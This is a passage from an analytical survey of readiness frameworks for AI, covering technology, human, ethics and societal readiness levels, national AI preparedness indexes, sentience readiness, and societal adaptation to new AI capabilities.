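- *Level 5*: researchers begin to hand the work over to a wider group that will make it into a product. Many projects stop here because managers struggle to commit the money, a problem known as the "valley of death".
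- *Levels 6 to 8*: engineers write product-quality code, connect it to the hospital's systems and test the final version, perhaps by running it alongside the doctors without showing them its answers.
- *Level 9*: the hospital uses the software, and engineers check whether its performance declines, for example after the hospital buys a different scanner.

Projects can also return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a *switchback*. If the software misses fractures in children because the sample contained only adults, the team may have to return to level 1 and collect new data. A review or a discovery during the work can trigger a switchback. At level 2 a project often splits, with some of the work continuing towards an application and the rest returning to research. This is more realistic than a scale on which projects only move up, since new data can overturn a result that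 seemed settled.

Lavin and colleagues illustrate the process with cases from medical diagnosis, consumer software, satellite imagery and particle physics. The cases show that teams can use it in very different fields, but establishing that it produces better systems would require comparing these teams with similar ones that worked in another way.

Lavin and colleagues give a system the level of its least ready part. Imagine a telephone service for patients with a speech recogniser at level 9, an appointment scheduler at 7 and a new module at 4 that judges how urgent each call is:

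system level = min(9, 7, 4) = 4

The average is about 6.7, which would make the service look nearly ready for a trial with patients, even though nobody has shown that it can recognise an emergency. Improving the speech recogniser would not raise the service's overall level. Raising the urgency module to 8 would bring the service to 7, the level of the scheduler. The service could also reach 7 immediately if the clinic removed the module and let a nurse judge urgency.

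The lowest readiness level among a system's parts is best understood as an upper limit on the system's own level, because parts that work separately may fail together. If a task relies on ten parts that each work 99% of the time, independently of one another, it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Engineers therefore still have to test the assembled system.

### RAIL's caps

In *RAIL*, published in August 2026, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez designed a scale on which excellent test results cannot compensate for a problem such as depending on data that the team had no right to use. They combined the Joint Research Centre's levels, the process of Lavin and colleagues, and a 2019 model by Tobias Eljasik-Swoboda and co-authors that examines six dimensions: the specification of the task, the existence, quality and legality of the data, the availability of expert knowledge, and the choice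 and tuning of the algorithm.

RAIL is a program that applies this scale to a written description of a project. One language-model agent assigns a provisional level, ℓ, according to the most realistic setting in which the project has demonstrated results. Six others each examine one dimension and set a cap, *c*, of 9 (no known problem), 6 or 4. Ordinary code then calculates the level:

level = min(ℓ, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, ρ)

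The last term, ρ, is 7 if the project is in a regulated field and its description does not mention certification, and 9 otherwise. A hospital pilot at level 7 whose right to use patient records is unclear would get min(7, 4, 7) = 4, where the caps of 9 are omitted. A final agent reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the approach on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution. With the original TRL scale in a single prompt, the language model gave the theses an average level of 4.7. With the Joint Research Centre's version, it gave them an average of 6.2 and put six at level 7. The average was 4.7 with the new scale in a single prompt and 4.5 with the full RAIL program.

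They conclude that the Joint Research Centre's version inflated the ratings, since few student projects are working prototypes in real settings. One thesis, for example, got a 7 for reconstructing a single object with a real camera. Their conclusion is plausible, but no experts had rated the theses, so the test cannot show which scale was most accurate. It does show that changing the criteria can move the average rating by a level and a half, so a TRL is hard to interpret without knowing which criteria were used.

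The separate agents made little difference. RAIL disagreed with the single prompt for the new scale on two of the ten theses, by one level each time, and took six times as long. In one case, the data-quality agent capped the thesis at 4 after finding a sentence, which the single prompt had missed, saying that the validation images of tomatoes were unbalanced between classes. But RAIL imposes a cap only when the description reveals a problem, so the student might have received a 5 by leaving that sentence out. A funder who relied on such ratings would give applicants a reason to omit problems.

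A language model's TRL ratings can be tested against experts' ratings. Vasquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Juan Betancourt and co-authors, in which a language-model assistant gave the same TRL as experts to four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three more. Eight prototypes are too few to establish how often such a program would be wrong.

### Human readiness

The X-ray software could reach level 9 and still do harm if doctors accept every warning without checking, or be useless if they ignore every warning. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) makes user preparation one of five conditions for deploying military AI. The system should also follow commanders' intentions, have test results that justify confidence in it, operate under proper oversight and use suitable data. It has to meet a minimum standard on each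 condition, so good data cannot make up for untrained operators.

Their *human readiness level* concerns whether operators understand the system's limits, have rules for when to intervene, and trust it about as much as it deserves. An armed force could assess this with exercises that test whether operators respond correctly to the system's recommendations. Browne and Bailey accept that the assessment is partly subjective, and that it comes late, because people need the real system or a good simulator to train on. They recommend training at least the key personnel before the first deployment.

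An American technical standard uses the same name for a different idea. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory describes it as a nine-level scale, which the American National Standards Institute approved in September 2021. The US Department of Defense announced in August 2025 that it had adopted the standard. Yalim and Handley (2025) write in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* that the standard measures how ready a technology is for its operators and maintainers. A drone with clear, well-tested controls could therefore score highly even if the unit receiving it had never practised with one, though Browne and Bailey would say that the unit was not ready.

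The extra conditions can sharply lower a rating. Vasquez and colleagues report that in case studies by Browne and two co-authors in 2024, commercial systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on a scale that included all five conditions. Success with ordinary customers is therefore weak evidence that a system is ready for combat.

### Rating uses instead of models

The main objection to using TRLs for general-purpose models is that the scale assumes a known function and environment. A driverless train may be ready for a metro line but not for an ordinary railway, and engineers can list the differences, such as level crossings and animals on the track. No one can make such a list for a language model, because its users decide what to do with it after release. At TRL 8, a system must meet its requirements, but nobody can write complete requirements for a model that accepts anything a person might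 type. Browne and Bailey add that a model can pass a field demonstration at TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

One possible reply is that people should rate each use of a model rather than the model itself. A language model that drafts discharge letters at one hospital, where a doctor checks each letter, could reach level 9 after a year of monitored use. The same model might be at level 3 for choosing drug doses. The two ratings are consistent because each use has its own function, environment and evidence.

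Some recent frameworks already move in this direction. Vasquez and colleagues rate a project against the range of settings it claims to be ready for, so a team that has tested its software in one hospital gets a lower level if it claims to be ready for all hospitals. They also describe an eleven-level scale, published by Benedikt Müller and co-authors in 2026, that requires a team to define the problem, audit its data and check legal compliance before it builds anything.

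The reply is convincing for a hospital or ministry deciding whether to adopt a particular tool. But it creates a lot of work because the rating depends on the version of the model. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital and every other customer have to collect new evidence for both the letters and the doses. Rating each use can also encourage narrow systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that when funders demand a high TRL, researchers may choose an easy special case and adjust their system until it works there.

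Ratings of approved uses also do not cover what else people may do with a model. A hospital can establish that its letter-writing tool is ready, but the developer cannot learn from this whether someone else could use the same model to break into the hospital's network.

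## Ethical readiness, 1980–2026

A technology readiness level shows whether a system works in the conditions where it will be used. But a system can work before anyone has decided whether it is fair, who is responsible for its mistakes, or whether people should use it at all. Ethicists have argued for decades about when to take up these questions, because it is possible to start too early as well as too late.

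### Collingridge's dilemma and speculative ethics

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. Once they know the effects, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, its engineers could have redesigned it in weeks, but nobody could yet study its effects on elections or teenagers. Fifteen years later, researchers had plenty of evidence, but publishers, advertisers and billions of users had arranged their work and habits around the feed.

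One response is to keep technologies flexible enough to correct later. Eline de Jong, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) that this is not enough. Designers have to foresee likely problems to know which parts to keep flexible, and in practice keeping a technology flexible often means only reviewing it periodically. Some harms also come from what a technology can do, however adaptable its design. A large quantum computer, for example, could break much of today's encryption. Similarly, a developer that lets anyone download an AI model cannot recall the copies.

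Starting ethical work early also has a disadvantage. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused writers on the ethics of nanotechnology of treating hypothetical scenarios as actual problems. Such an argument might begin, "If brain implants could read thoughts, employers might demand access to the data." A few pages later, the author treats this ability as real and proposes rules for employers, without having shown that any implant could do this. Time spent on such scenarios may lead ethicists to neglect the problems of implants that patients already have.

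Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethics should not confine itself to existing technology, and that people can usefully anticipate possible futures. In 2009 Nordmann, writing with Arie Rip, accepted that ethics needs some controlled speculation. The remaining disagreement is about how much speculation is useful and what should constrain it.

De Jong also cites Huw Price's argument that even an unlikely scenario may deserve attention if the harm would be vast. This argument is reasonable when someone can at least roughly estimate the probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of harming a million people means 10,000 expected victims, while a one-in-ten-million chance means 0.1. If nobody can say which probability is closer to the truth, multiplying probability by harm gives little guidance.

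### De Jong's ethics readiness levels

De Jong proposes matching ethical questions to a technology's maturity. *Outcomes-oriented ethics* assesses a technology's consequences. For AI, these include the effects of design choices and particular uses, as well as wider changes such as lost skills and reduced privacy. *Meaning-oriented ethics* examines the hopes and assumptions people attach to a technology, and how it may change concepts such as autonomy. It can start before the technology exists, because people are already making promises about it.

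Suppose a company announces an AI tutor that will replace most classroom teaching within ten years. Nobody can yet measure whether it improves exam results or leaks pupils' data. But people can already ask why the company treats teaching as the delivery of information, who would gain power over schools, and whether anyone has consulted the pupils and teachers it would affect.

De Jong uses *ethics readiness* to mean how detailed an ethical examination a technology can support at its current stage. She pairs three ethics readiness levels (ERLs) with the technology readiness scale:

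| ERL | TRL | What people know | Suitable approach | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–3 | Little about whether, how or when the technology will materialise | Meaning-oriented | The technology as a whole |
| Middle | 4–6 | That the technology is feasible, and roughly what devices and uses to expect | Both | Particular devices and uses |
| High | 7–9 | Some of its effects in real use | Mainly outcomes-oriented | Detailed features and effects |

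A high level means that people can examine a technology closely, not that the technology is ethical or that people have agreed on how to treat it. De Jong avoids the phrase "ethical readiness" because it might suggest that a technology conforms to ethical values. Live facial recognition, for example, is ready for detailed scrutiny because police in London use it, so researchers can count the people it wrongly identifies and check which groups they belong to. Even so, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019.

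De Jong tests her scale on quantum technologies. She places quantum computing and quantum communication at TRL 1 to 3, so she recommends examining the visions behind them. Quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make more sensitive measurements, is between the middle and high levels, and ethicists could already study its likely effects in detail. Yet she finds that the literature concentrates on the possible impacts of computing and communication and relatively neglects sensing.

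Encryption is a difficult case for the scale. Governments and standards bodies are already preparing codes that quantum computers could not break, although such computers are still at a low level. De Jong accepts that the severity of the threat may justify studying outcomes this early, but leaves the conditions for such exceptions to further research. This matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable computer exists, so a study that waits for a high ethics readiness level could come too late to protect a secret that has to last thirty years.

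De Jong's doctoral thesis, *Technological Understanding and Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2026), adds that useful ethical discussion requires understanding what a technology can do and what people may use it for. It develops the framework through quantum technologies. Applying it to AI raises two difficulties. A language model's TRL depends on what it is used for, so it has no single ethics readiness level either. The scale also assumes that questions of meaning become less relevant as a technology matures, but in schools the question of what counts as a student's own work became urgent only when students had AI tools. Whether handing in an AI-drafted essay is cheating depends on the answer.

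### Rating the ethical work on an AI system

*Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence* (Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum, 2025) also uses the name "ethics readiness levels", but for a measure of how far a team has built ethical reflection into the design of an AI system. Ethics experts and engineers work through a branching questionnaire, with questions chosen to suit the technology and its use, and repeat the evaluation as the design changes.

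*Ethics Readiness of AI*, a summary by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI, describes the four levels. A team identifies the ethical issues, works out how they affect one another, resolves the tensions in the design, and then sets up controls such as audits or certification. For example, a team might recognise that keeping more records would make a system easier to audit but less private, and choose to store only some of them.

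Adomaitis and colleagues tried the method on an AI tool that generates facial sketches for police and on an industrial robot that works alongside people. They report that it led to concrete design changes. According to OwnYourAI, the sketch tool was at TRL 4 to 5 when it received a negative score, which put it at level 0. After twelve months and some pilot programmes, it scored 2.38. De Jong's scale would have placed the tool at the middle level from the start, because it depends on the maturity of the technology rather than on how much ethical work the team has done.

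According to OwnYourAI, the robot's overall rating was the score of its weakest group of questions, much as Lavin and colleagues rate a system by its least ready part. The score for compliance with the EU's AI Act rose from 1.705 to 2.705, but data protection stayed at 2.300, which became the new overall rating. The two cases are weak evidence for the method because neither compares the team with similar teams that did not use the questionnaire. The sketch tool's pilots, for example, might have prompted the same changes without the questionnaire.

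Scores to three decimal places also look more exact than the judgements behind them. Unzueta, Darra and colleagues (2026) warn in *The MultiRATE Holistic Readiness Level framework for civil security technologies* that numerical readiness scales can create a false sense of precision, though their own framework has seven scales, including one for law, privacy and ethics. They also complain that researchers keep using the same acronyms for different concepts. This has now happened with "ERL".

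*REBAR* (2026) comes closer to what most people would mean by an ethically ready machine. It rates the ethical maturity of autonomous systems by the degree to which they are responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable. However, someone has to decide what "equitable" requires before it can be measured.

### Agreement on principles, disagreement on use

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but solidarity appeared in only 6. *E-LENS* (2025) overstates the agreement by listing all eleven as principles on which guidelines commonly converge. The 2019 review found that guidelines differed over what even the popular principles meant and how to implement them.

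Suppose an employer uses AI to screen two groups of 100 job applicants. In the first group 80 people could do the job, and in the second 60 could, perhaps because fewer had access to training. A perfectly accurate program would accept 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. This is fair in the sense of treating equally capable people alike, but not in the sense of accepting both groups at the same rate. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to reject capable people, accept people who cannot yet do the job, or both. A guideline that requires fairness without defining it leaves the employer to choose between these meanings.

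Most guidelines also lack concrete thresholds for intervention, according to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026). American hiring guidelines from 1978 include one, the "four-fifths rule". Under this rule, regulators generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The accurate program would fall below that threshold, since 60 is 75% of 80. Such a result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the employer did anything wrong.

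Hladíková, Martinho and Wang, in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, find that the use of ethical principles by practitioners has not kept pace with the literature. They blame abstract language, poor accessibility and too little practical guidance. Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *E-LENS* turns each principle into a hierarchy of questions. Transparency, for example, becomes questions about traceability, communication and explainability.
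- *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) has developers complete questionnaires. An ethics board then rates the system's impact on each principle as high, intermediate or low.
- Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow's "Ethics by Design for AI" turns six values into tasks for each phase of development, so that engineers deal with them during the work instead of in an audit afterwards.

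These procedures make it harder to overlook a question, but none of them determines which of the two kinds of fairness the employer should choose, so people can use the same checklist and still disagree.

### Whether to build AGI

Researchers in AI *alignment* try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They usually assume that someone will build AGI, and they study how to make it safe. Whether AGI is worth building is a meaning-oriented question in de Jong's terms, so people can discuss it before they know how AGI would work.

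In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that general intelligence may not be as valuable as people assume. He accepts that it has let humans settle every continent and eradicate smallpox, but thinks people judge success by what they happen to be good at. He proposes a more neutral measure based on how long a lineage survives. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to threaten its own existence, and that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this problem. He concludes that researchers have a duty of caution, especially if an AGI might be conscious, but does not ask them to abandon AI.

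The evolutionary comparison is weak. It compares one species, humans, with whole lineages, and the primate lineage is itself tens of millions of years old. It also considers only lineages that survived. Trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they died out about 250 million years ago. Most people also care about more than how long their species lasts, and would not give up vaccines even if that let humans last as long as horseshoe crabs have.

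Klotz's claim about aligned AGI is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the evolutionary record. A system that does what its users want would also help users who want a biological weapon, unless its developers prevent it. Solving alignment would therefore not settle whether people should build AGI or who should decide.

### Preparing for possible AI sentience

*Sentience* is the capacity to feel pleasure or suffering. If an AI system had it, people would have to consider how they treat the system as well as what it does to them. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues assessed the AI systems of the time against six theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness, though they thought future systems might qualify. Global workspace theory links consciousness to specialised processes that share information through a common workspace. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini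 argue that some language-model agents may already be conscious if this theory is correct. In a 2025 survey of 67 specialists, the median estimate was a 20% chance that someone will create digital minds by 2030.

Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, takes no position on whether AI will become sentient. The index, published in March 2026, rates how well 30 countries and the European Union could respond if credible claims arose. It has six categories, each scored from 0 to 100:

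| Category | Weight | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | 20% | Laws that could accommodate claims about AI's moral status | 38.2 |
| Professional readiness | 20% | Guidance and training in health care, law, media and technology | 16.5 |
| Institutional engagement | 15% | Work on AI sentience by government, research and civil society | 20.4 |
| Research environment | 15% | Academic work on consciousness, including in AI | 50.2 |
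| Public discourse | 15% | The quality of public debate | 24.1 |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% | The ability of institutions to handle new problems | 49.9 |

Language models assigned the scores using written criteria, and Rost's organisation, the Harder Problem Project, revised them with help from advisers. The overall score is a weighted average. For the United Kingdom, the published category scores give:

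0.20 × (55 + 20) + 0.15 × (35 + 70 + 40 + 75) = 48

The published total is 49. Rost says the totals use unrounded figures, but rounding the categories to whole numbers can shift their average by at most half a point. Sweden's categories average 33, more than three points below its published total of 36.25, so the data probably contain errors.

The United Kingdom came first, followed by the European Union (46.75) and the United States (45.25). Eight jurisdictions were "partially prepared" (40–59), 21 were "minimally prepared" (20–39), and Russia and Turkey were "unprepared". Rost partly attributes the British lead to the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which created a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals.

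The exact ranking means little. When Rost's team repeated the scoring, the Netherlands scored between 30.4 and 50.3, and the United States between 38.5 and 50.3. The lowest American score is below the threshold of 40, although Rost writes that the country's rating stayed in the same band throughout. The order does not depend much on the formula, since changing the weights hardly affected it. But the underlying scores could still be wrong, and no independent experts scored the countries without seeing the models' answers.

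Some scores also measure the capacity to govern AI in general. Mexico got the highest policy score, 62, largely because its legislators had worked on AI bills. China scored well for institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees, though Rost acknowledges that these committees do not study AI consciousness. The overall scores therefore probably overstate how prepared countries are for AI sentience.

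The finding about professions is more convincing, since all 31 jurisdictions scored at least 15 points lower on professional readiness than on research. Rost notes that therapists already see patients who grieve when a company alters or shuts down an AI companion, and that the clinical literature gives therapists little guidance.

Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics applies here too, because preparing for sentient AI might distract from harms that AI already causes. Rost replies that the burden of preparing is small compared with the consequences of being unprepared, and that much of the preparation would be useful anyway. He concedes that preparation might encourage people to attribute sentience to AI too early, but in an American survey he cites, one in five adults already believed that some AI systems are sentient. Therapists and courts may therefore have to deal with that belief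 even if it is false.

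## Measuring the readiness of society, 2010s–2026

A town council can buy an AI system that works and has passed an ethics review, and still find that its staff refuse to use it or that the law forbids it. Research funders have tried to rate this kind of readiness for single projects, and international organisations have tried to do so for whole countries. Both mostly measure how well people can adopt a technology. Other researchers start from the harm a new capability could do, and ask what a society must change before that capability becomes common.

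### Societal readiness levels

Innovation Fund Denmark (2019), a public body that finances research, defines a *societal readiness level* (SRL) as a measure of how far society has adapted to a particular project, product or technology. The table illustrates the scale's nine levels with an imaginary Danish council that wants to use AI software to plan home visits to elderly people.

| SRL | What the project has done | Home-care example |
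|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified the problem and society's readiness | Carers lose hours to travel, and some clients distrust automated planning |
| 2 | Proposed a solution, estimated its impact and identified stakeholders | The team lists carers, clients, relatives and the union |
| 3 | Begun testing with stakeholders | A few carers comment on sample plans |
| 4 | Validated the problem in a pilot | A pilot in one district confirms that poor routes cause missed visits |
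| 5 | Had stakeholders validate the solution | Carers and clients in the district find the plans workable |
| 6 | Demonstrated the solution and gathered feedback on its impact | The district uses the plans for a month and counts missed visits |
| 7 | Refined the solution and retested it if necessary | Clients can now keep the same carer |
| 8 | Completed the solution and a plan for societal adaptation | The council has final software, a training schedule and a complaints procedure |
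| 9 | Proven the solution in its real setting | Carers use the software every day |

A project at a low level can still qualify, but the lower the level, the better the applicants' plan for raising it has to be. At levels 1 to 3, they only need to reflect on how people might react. From level 4, they must describe the expected adaptation specifically and, where possible, test it. From level 7, they carry out the plan.

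Societal readiness levels differ from technology readiness levels mainly in who supplies the evidence. Engineers could show, without consulting any clients, that the planning software finds short routes, so it might reach level 8 on the technical scale but only level 3 on the societal one.

Societal readiness can also fall while the technology stays the same. If another council's software leaked clients' addresses, people might refuse to share theirs. Marit Sprenkeling of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, told Science|Business that technology can be controlled in a way society can't, so a team at technology readiness level 8 doesn't really expect to go back to a lower level.

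The Danish fund uses the levels to choose between projects. René Damkjer, who runs its Grand Solutions programme, told Science|Business that applicants have to give a level and justify it, and that those who misunderstand the scale may lose funding. Some copy their technology readiness level and cannot explain why. The wording makes this mistake easy, since "proven in relevant environment" could describe the top of either scale. A project can also reach level 8 with a complete plan for adaptation, before anyone has adapted.

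Nobody had yet shown that the levels lead to better results. When Damkjer spoke, the first projects to use them were only just finishing, and he hoped to see within three to five years whether the levels correlated with impact. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because the fund favours projects it already considers close to use.

TNO's own scale, the *societal embeddedness levels*, is broader and covers environmental effects, regulation and finance as well as public opinion. Its four levels correspond to stages of the technical scale. TNO developed them for energy technologies such as hydrogen, and Sprenkeling reports that projects often have a very high technical level and a very low societal one.

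Like technology readiness levels, these scales are better for rating a particular use of AI than for rating a general-purpose model. National indexes avoid this problem by rating countries instead of technology.

### How countries are rated

National AI indexes with similar names measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares indexes of government services, investment and innovation, and human rights, among other subjects. A country can therefore lead one index and do badly on another, even if both are accurate.

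The International Monetary Fund (IMF) rates how prepared economies are to *adopt* AI, whether or not they can invent it. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies as of 2023 and has four equally weighted dimensions:

- *Digital infrastructure*, such as internet access, secure servers and online public services.
- *Human capital and labour market policies*, such as schooling, digital skills, retraining and social protection.
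- *Innovation and economic integration*, such as research spending, credit and low tariffs.
- *Regulation and ethics*, which covers the quality of government and how well the law adapts to digital business.

The IMF first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If the worst-connected country had 10 internet users per 100 people and the best-connected had 100, a country with 55 would score (55 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 0.5. Because the score is relative, it would fall if the lowest and highest values both rose and the country stayed at 55. The IMF then averages the indicator scores within each dimension, and then the four dimension scores.

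The exam-preparation site Khan Global Studies lists how much each dimension contributes to India's score. Each can contribute at most 0.25, so multiplying a dimension's contribution by four gives its score out of 1.

| Dimension | Contribution | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Human capital and labour market | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Innovation and economic integration | 0.11 | 0.44 |
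| Regulation and ethics | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| India's index score | 0.49 (sum) | 0.49 (average) |

The total agrees with India's score of 0.493 in *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper. The parts that Khan Global Studies lists for Singapore add up to 0.73, but the published total is 0.80. The error is probably in Singapore's 0.12 for human capital, which is no higher than India's and would have to be about 0.19 if the other three parts are right.

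Singapore came first in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, followed by Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77). *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. Khan Global Studies puts South Sudan and Afghanistan last, but the IMF withdrew both countries' overall scores in December 2024 because it had too little data. The IMF also advises against using the index for rankings, since several indicators rest on people's perceptions.

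Earlier editions of an index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2025) replaced this with a broader measure. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. The pillars include policy capacity, AI infrastructure and resilience.

*Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China came sixth with 75.55 and Singapore seventh in the December 2025 results. The Philippines came 49th with 57.76, despite low scores for infrastructure and resilience. Egypt came 51st with 57.5, about a quarter of a point lower.

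Egypt also shows that a country can score much higher on AI policy than on the rest of the index. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reports that Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, level with the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia. Egypt's overall score was 57.5, so if the six pillars had equal weight, its other five would average (6 × 57.5 − 100)/5 = 49. Egypt has risen 14 places since 2024, but Oxford Insights changed what the index measures between the two editions, so the rise is weak evidence that Egypt's government improved.

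UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its *Readiness Assessment Methodology* in 2023 to help governments apply the recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021. National experts answer questions in five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, such as the share of people online. Others describe, for example, whether citizens can challenge an automated decision. The methodology does not weight the answers or combine them into an overall score, which makes it hard to compare countries' readiness. Each country instead gets a report with recommendations, which is more useful than a score to a ministry that wants to know which law to change. Chile and Morocco were among the early participants.

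### The capacity to profit and the capacity to withstand harm

The IMF's index mostly measures the capacity to profit from AI. By a rough calculation from its list of indicators, protection against harm makes up about 7% of the index. Two of the 11 indicators for human capital and labour market policies, social protection and retraining policies, would clearly help people who lose their jobs. Each counts for 1/11 of a quarter of the index, or 2.3%, slightly less than the reliability of the postal service. Secure internet servers, one of ten indicators of digital infrastructure, count for another 2.5%.

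Counting the quality of government as protection raises the share by 12.5 percentage points, to about a fifth. That count is generous, because effective governments can also use their competence to attract investment. The other half of "regulation and ethics" measures how well the law adapts to digital business models. No indicator measures whether a country has rules on AI or enforces them.

Some indicators could even rise as readiness falls. Countries score higher if individual firms set wages, because firms can then adjust pay quickly and compete for skilled workers. The IMF acknowledges that centralised bargaining may protect workers' rights and help them retrain in their existing jobs. A country that abandoned centralised bargaining could therefore rise in the index while its workers became less protected.

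A country's score also depends heavily on how advanced its economy already is. Mandon compared the scores of 125 economies with their *economic complexity*, the variety and sophistication of what a country exports and researches, and found that complexity accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. Life expectancy in 1960 was also among the most reliable predictors of a country's score in 2023. This does not prove that the index is wrong, since rich and educated countries probably are better placed to adopt AI, but the score may add little information beyond a country's level of development.

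Mandon therefore looks for countries that do better than their economies would predict. Rwanda scored 0.437 against a prediction of 0.388, and the World Bank notes that it has a dedicated office for responsible AI and privacy laws in line with international standards. The United States scored 0.771, below its prediction of 0.803. The method is useful, but the paper's lists are inconsistent. Its text counts China and India as overperformers and Brazil as an underperformer, while its table shows the reverse for all three. The text fits the paper's own rule, since Brazil scored 0.501 against a prediction of 0.633.

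All these indexes are defensible, because wealth, education and competent officials help a society recover from almost anything, including unforeseen harms. A country with secure servers and good universities will probably deal with AI-written malware more easily than one without them. However, wealthy countries also put more hospitals, banks and power stations online, where attackers can reach them. Oxford Insights has improved its index by making resilience a separate pillar, but the Philippines could still rise seven places despite a low resilience score. Finding out whether a country could withstand a particular harm requires tracing how that harm would happen.

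### Adapting to a capability that already exists

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues take this approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Developers can also reduce harm by changing the model or limiting who may use it, but this becomes harder as more companies learn to build similar models. It also blocks good uses along with bad ones.

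They follow a harm from the use of a system, through the first damage, to its wider effects, and look for places to intervene. Suppose criminals use AI to imitate a finance director's voice and order a payment:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely. Police could pursue the gangs, or a law could raise the penalty.
- *Defence* accepts that someone will try and stops the attempt from doing damage. The company could require staff to call the director back on a known number before they pay.
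- *Remedy* limits the consequences after the money has gone. Banks could freeze the receiving account, and insurers could compensate the company.

Calling back to confirm a payment request works whichever AI model the criminals used, including one unknown to regulators, but it also slows every honest payment. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice. On this view, a society is resilient if it can complete the cycle fast enough. A national index based on broadband and tariffs barely measures that ability.

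How quickly society must adapt to a new AI capability depends on the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, called this period an *adaptation buffer* in 2025. The first model to reach a given capability is usually expensive and belongs to one of a few companies. Others then reproduce the capability at falling cost. Toner argues that trying to stop this spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls, so governments should use the delay to prepare.

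The lag between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open models, which anyone can download, gives a rough estimate of the buffer. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024. In October 2025, it used a broader index of capabilities and estimated an average lag of about three months.

In a hypothetical case, a closed model that can find exploitable flaws in hospital scanners appears on 1 January 2027. Its developer takes two weeks to warn the manufacturers, who need six weeks to write fixes. Hospitals then spend four months testing and installing them, because a faulty update could stop a scanner during treatment. They finish in late June. If open models lag closed ones by one year, that is about six months before an open model could find the same flaws. If the lag is only three months, attackers could have such a model from 1 April,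 and many scanners would remain vulnerable for nearly three months.

The manufacturers could write their fixes faster, but the hospitals take four months to install them, longer than the whole three-month buffer. It would help more if the hospitals installed urgent updates within a month or disconnected old scanners from the internet. The developer could also give defenders access before anyone else, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

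The lag is an uncertain guide to the buffer for any single capability. An open model may match a closed one on average but be much worse at finding flaws in hospital scanners, which would give hospitals more time. But the buffer starts when the capability first exists, perhaps months before the developer announces it, and thieves could end it at any moment by copying the model's files. Some harms have no quick defence. If a model made it easier to design a dangerous virus, three months would be too short to stockpile vaccines or improve ventilation in public buildings. Toner's argument is strongest where defenders can act quickly, and governments have to start on slower defences before the capability appears.

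### Adoption, jobs and law by late 2026

Measures of AI adoption depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and about 18% of firms said yes by the end of the year. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording, since a bakery that uses a chatbot for its advertising could now answer yes. Neither figure measures how much a firm relies on AI, or whether it could cope if the system failed.

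The evidence on young workers is harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to estimate the 19% employment gap for Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The gap was 13% in their first version, from August 2025. They compared young and older workers within the same firms, so firms shrinking overall could not explain the result. They found the decline mainly where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, and it persisted when they excluded technology companies.

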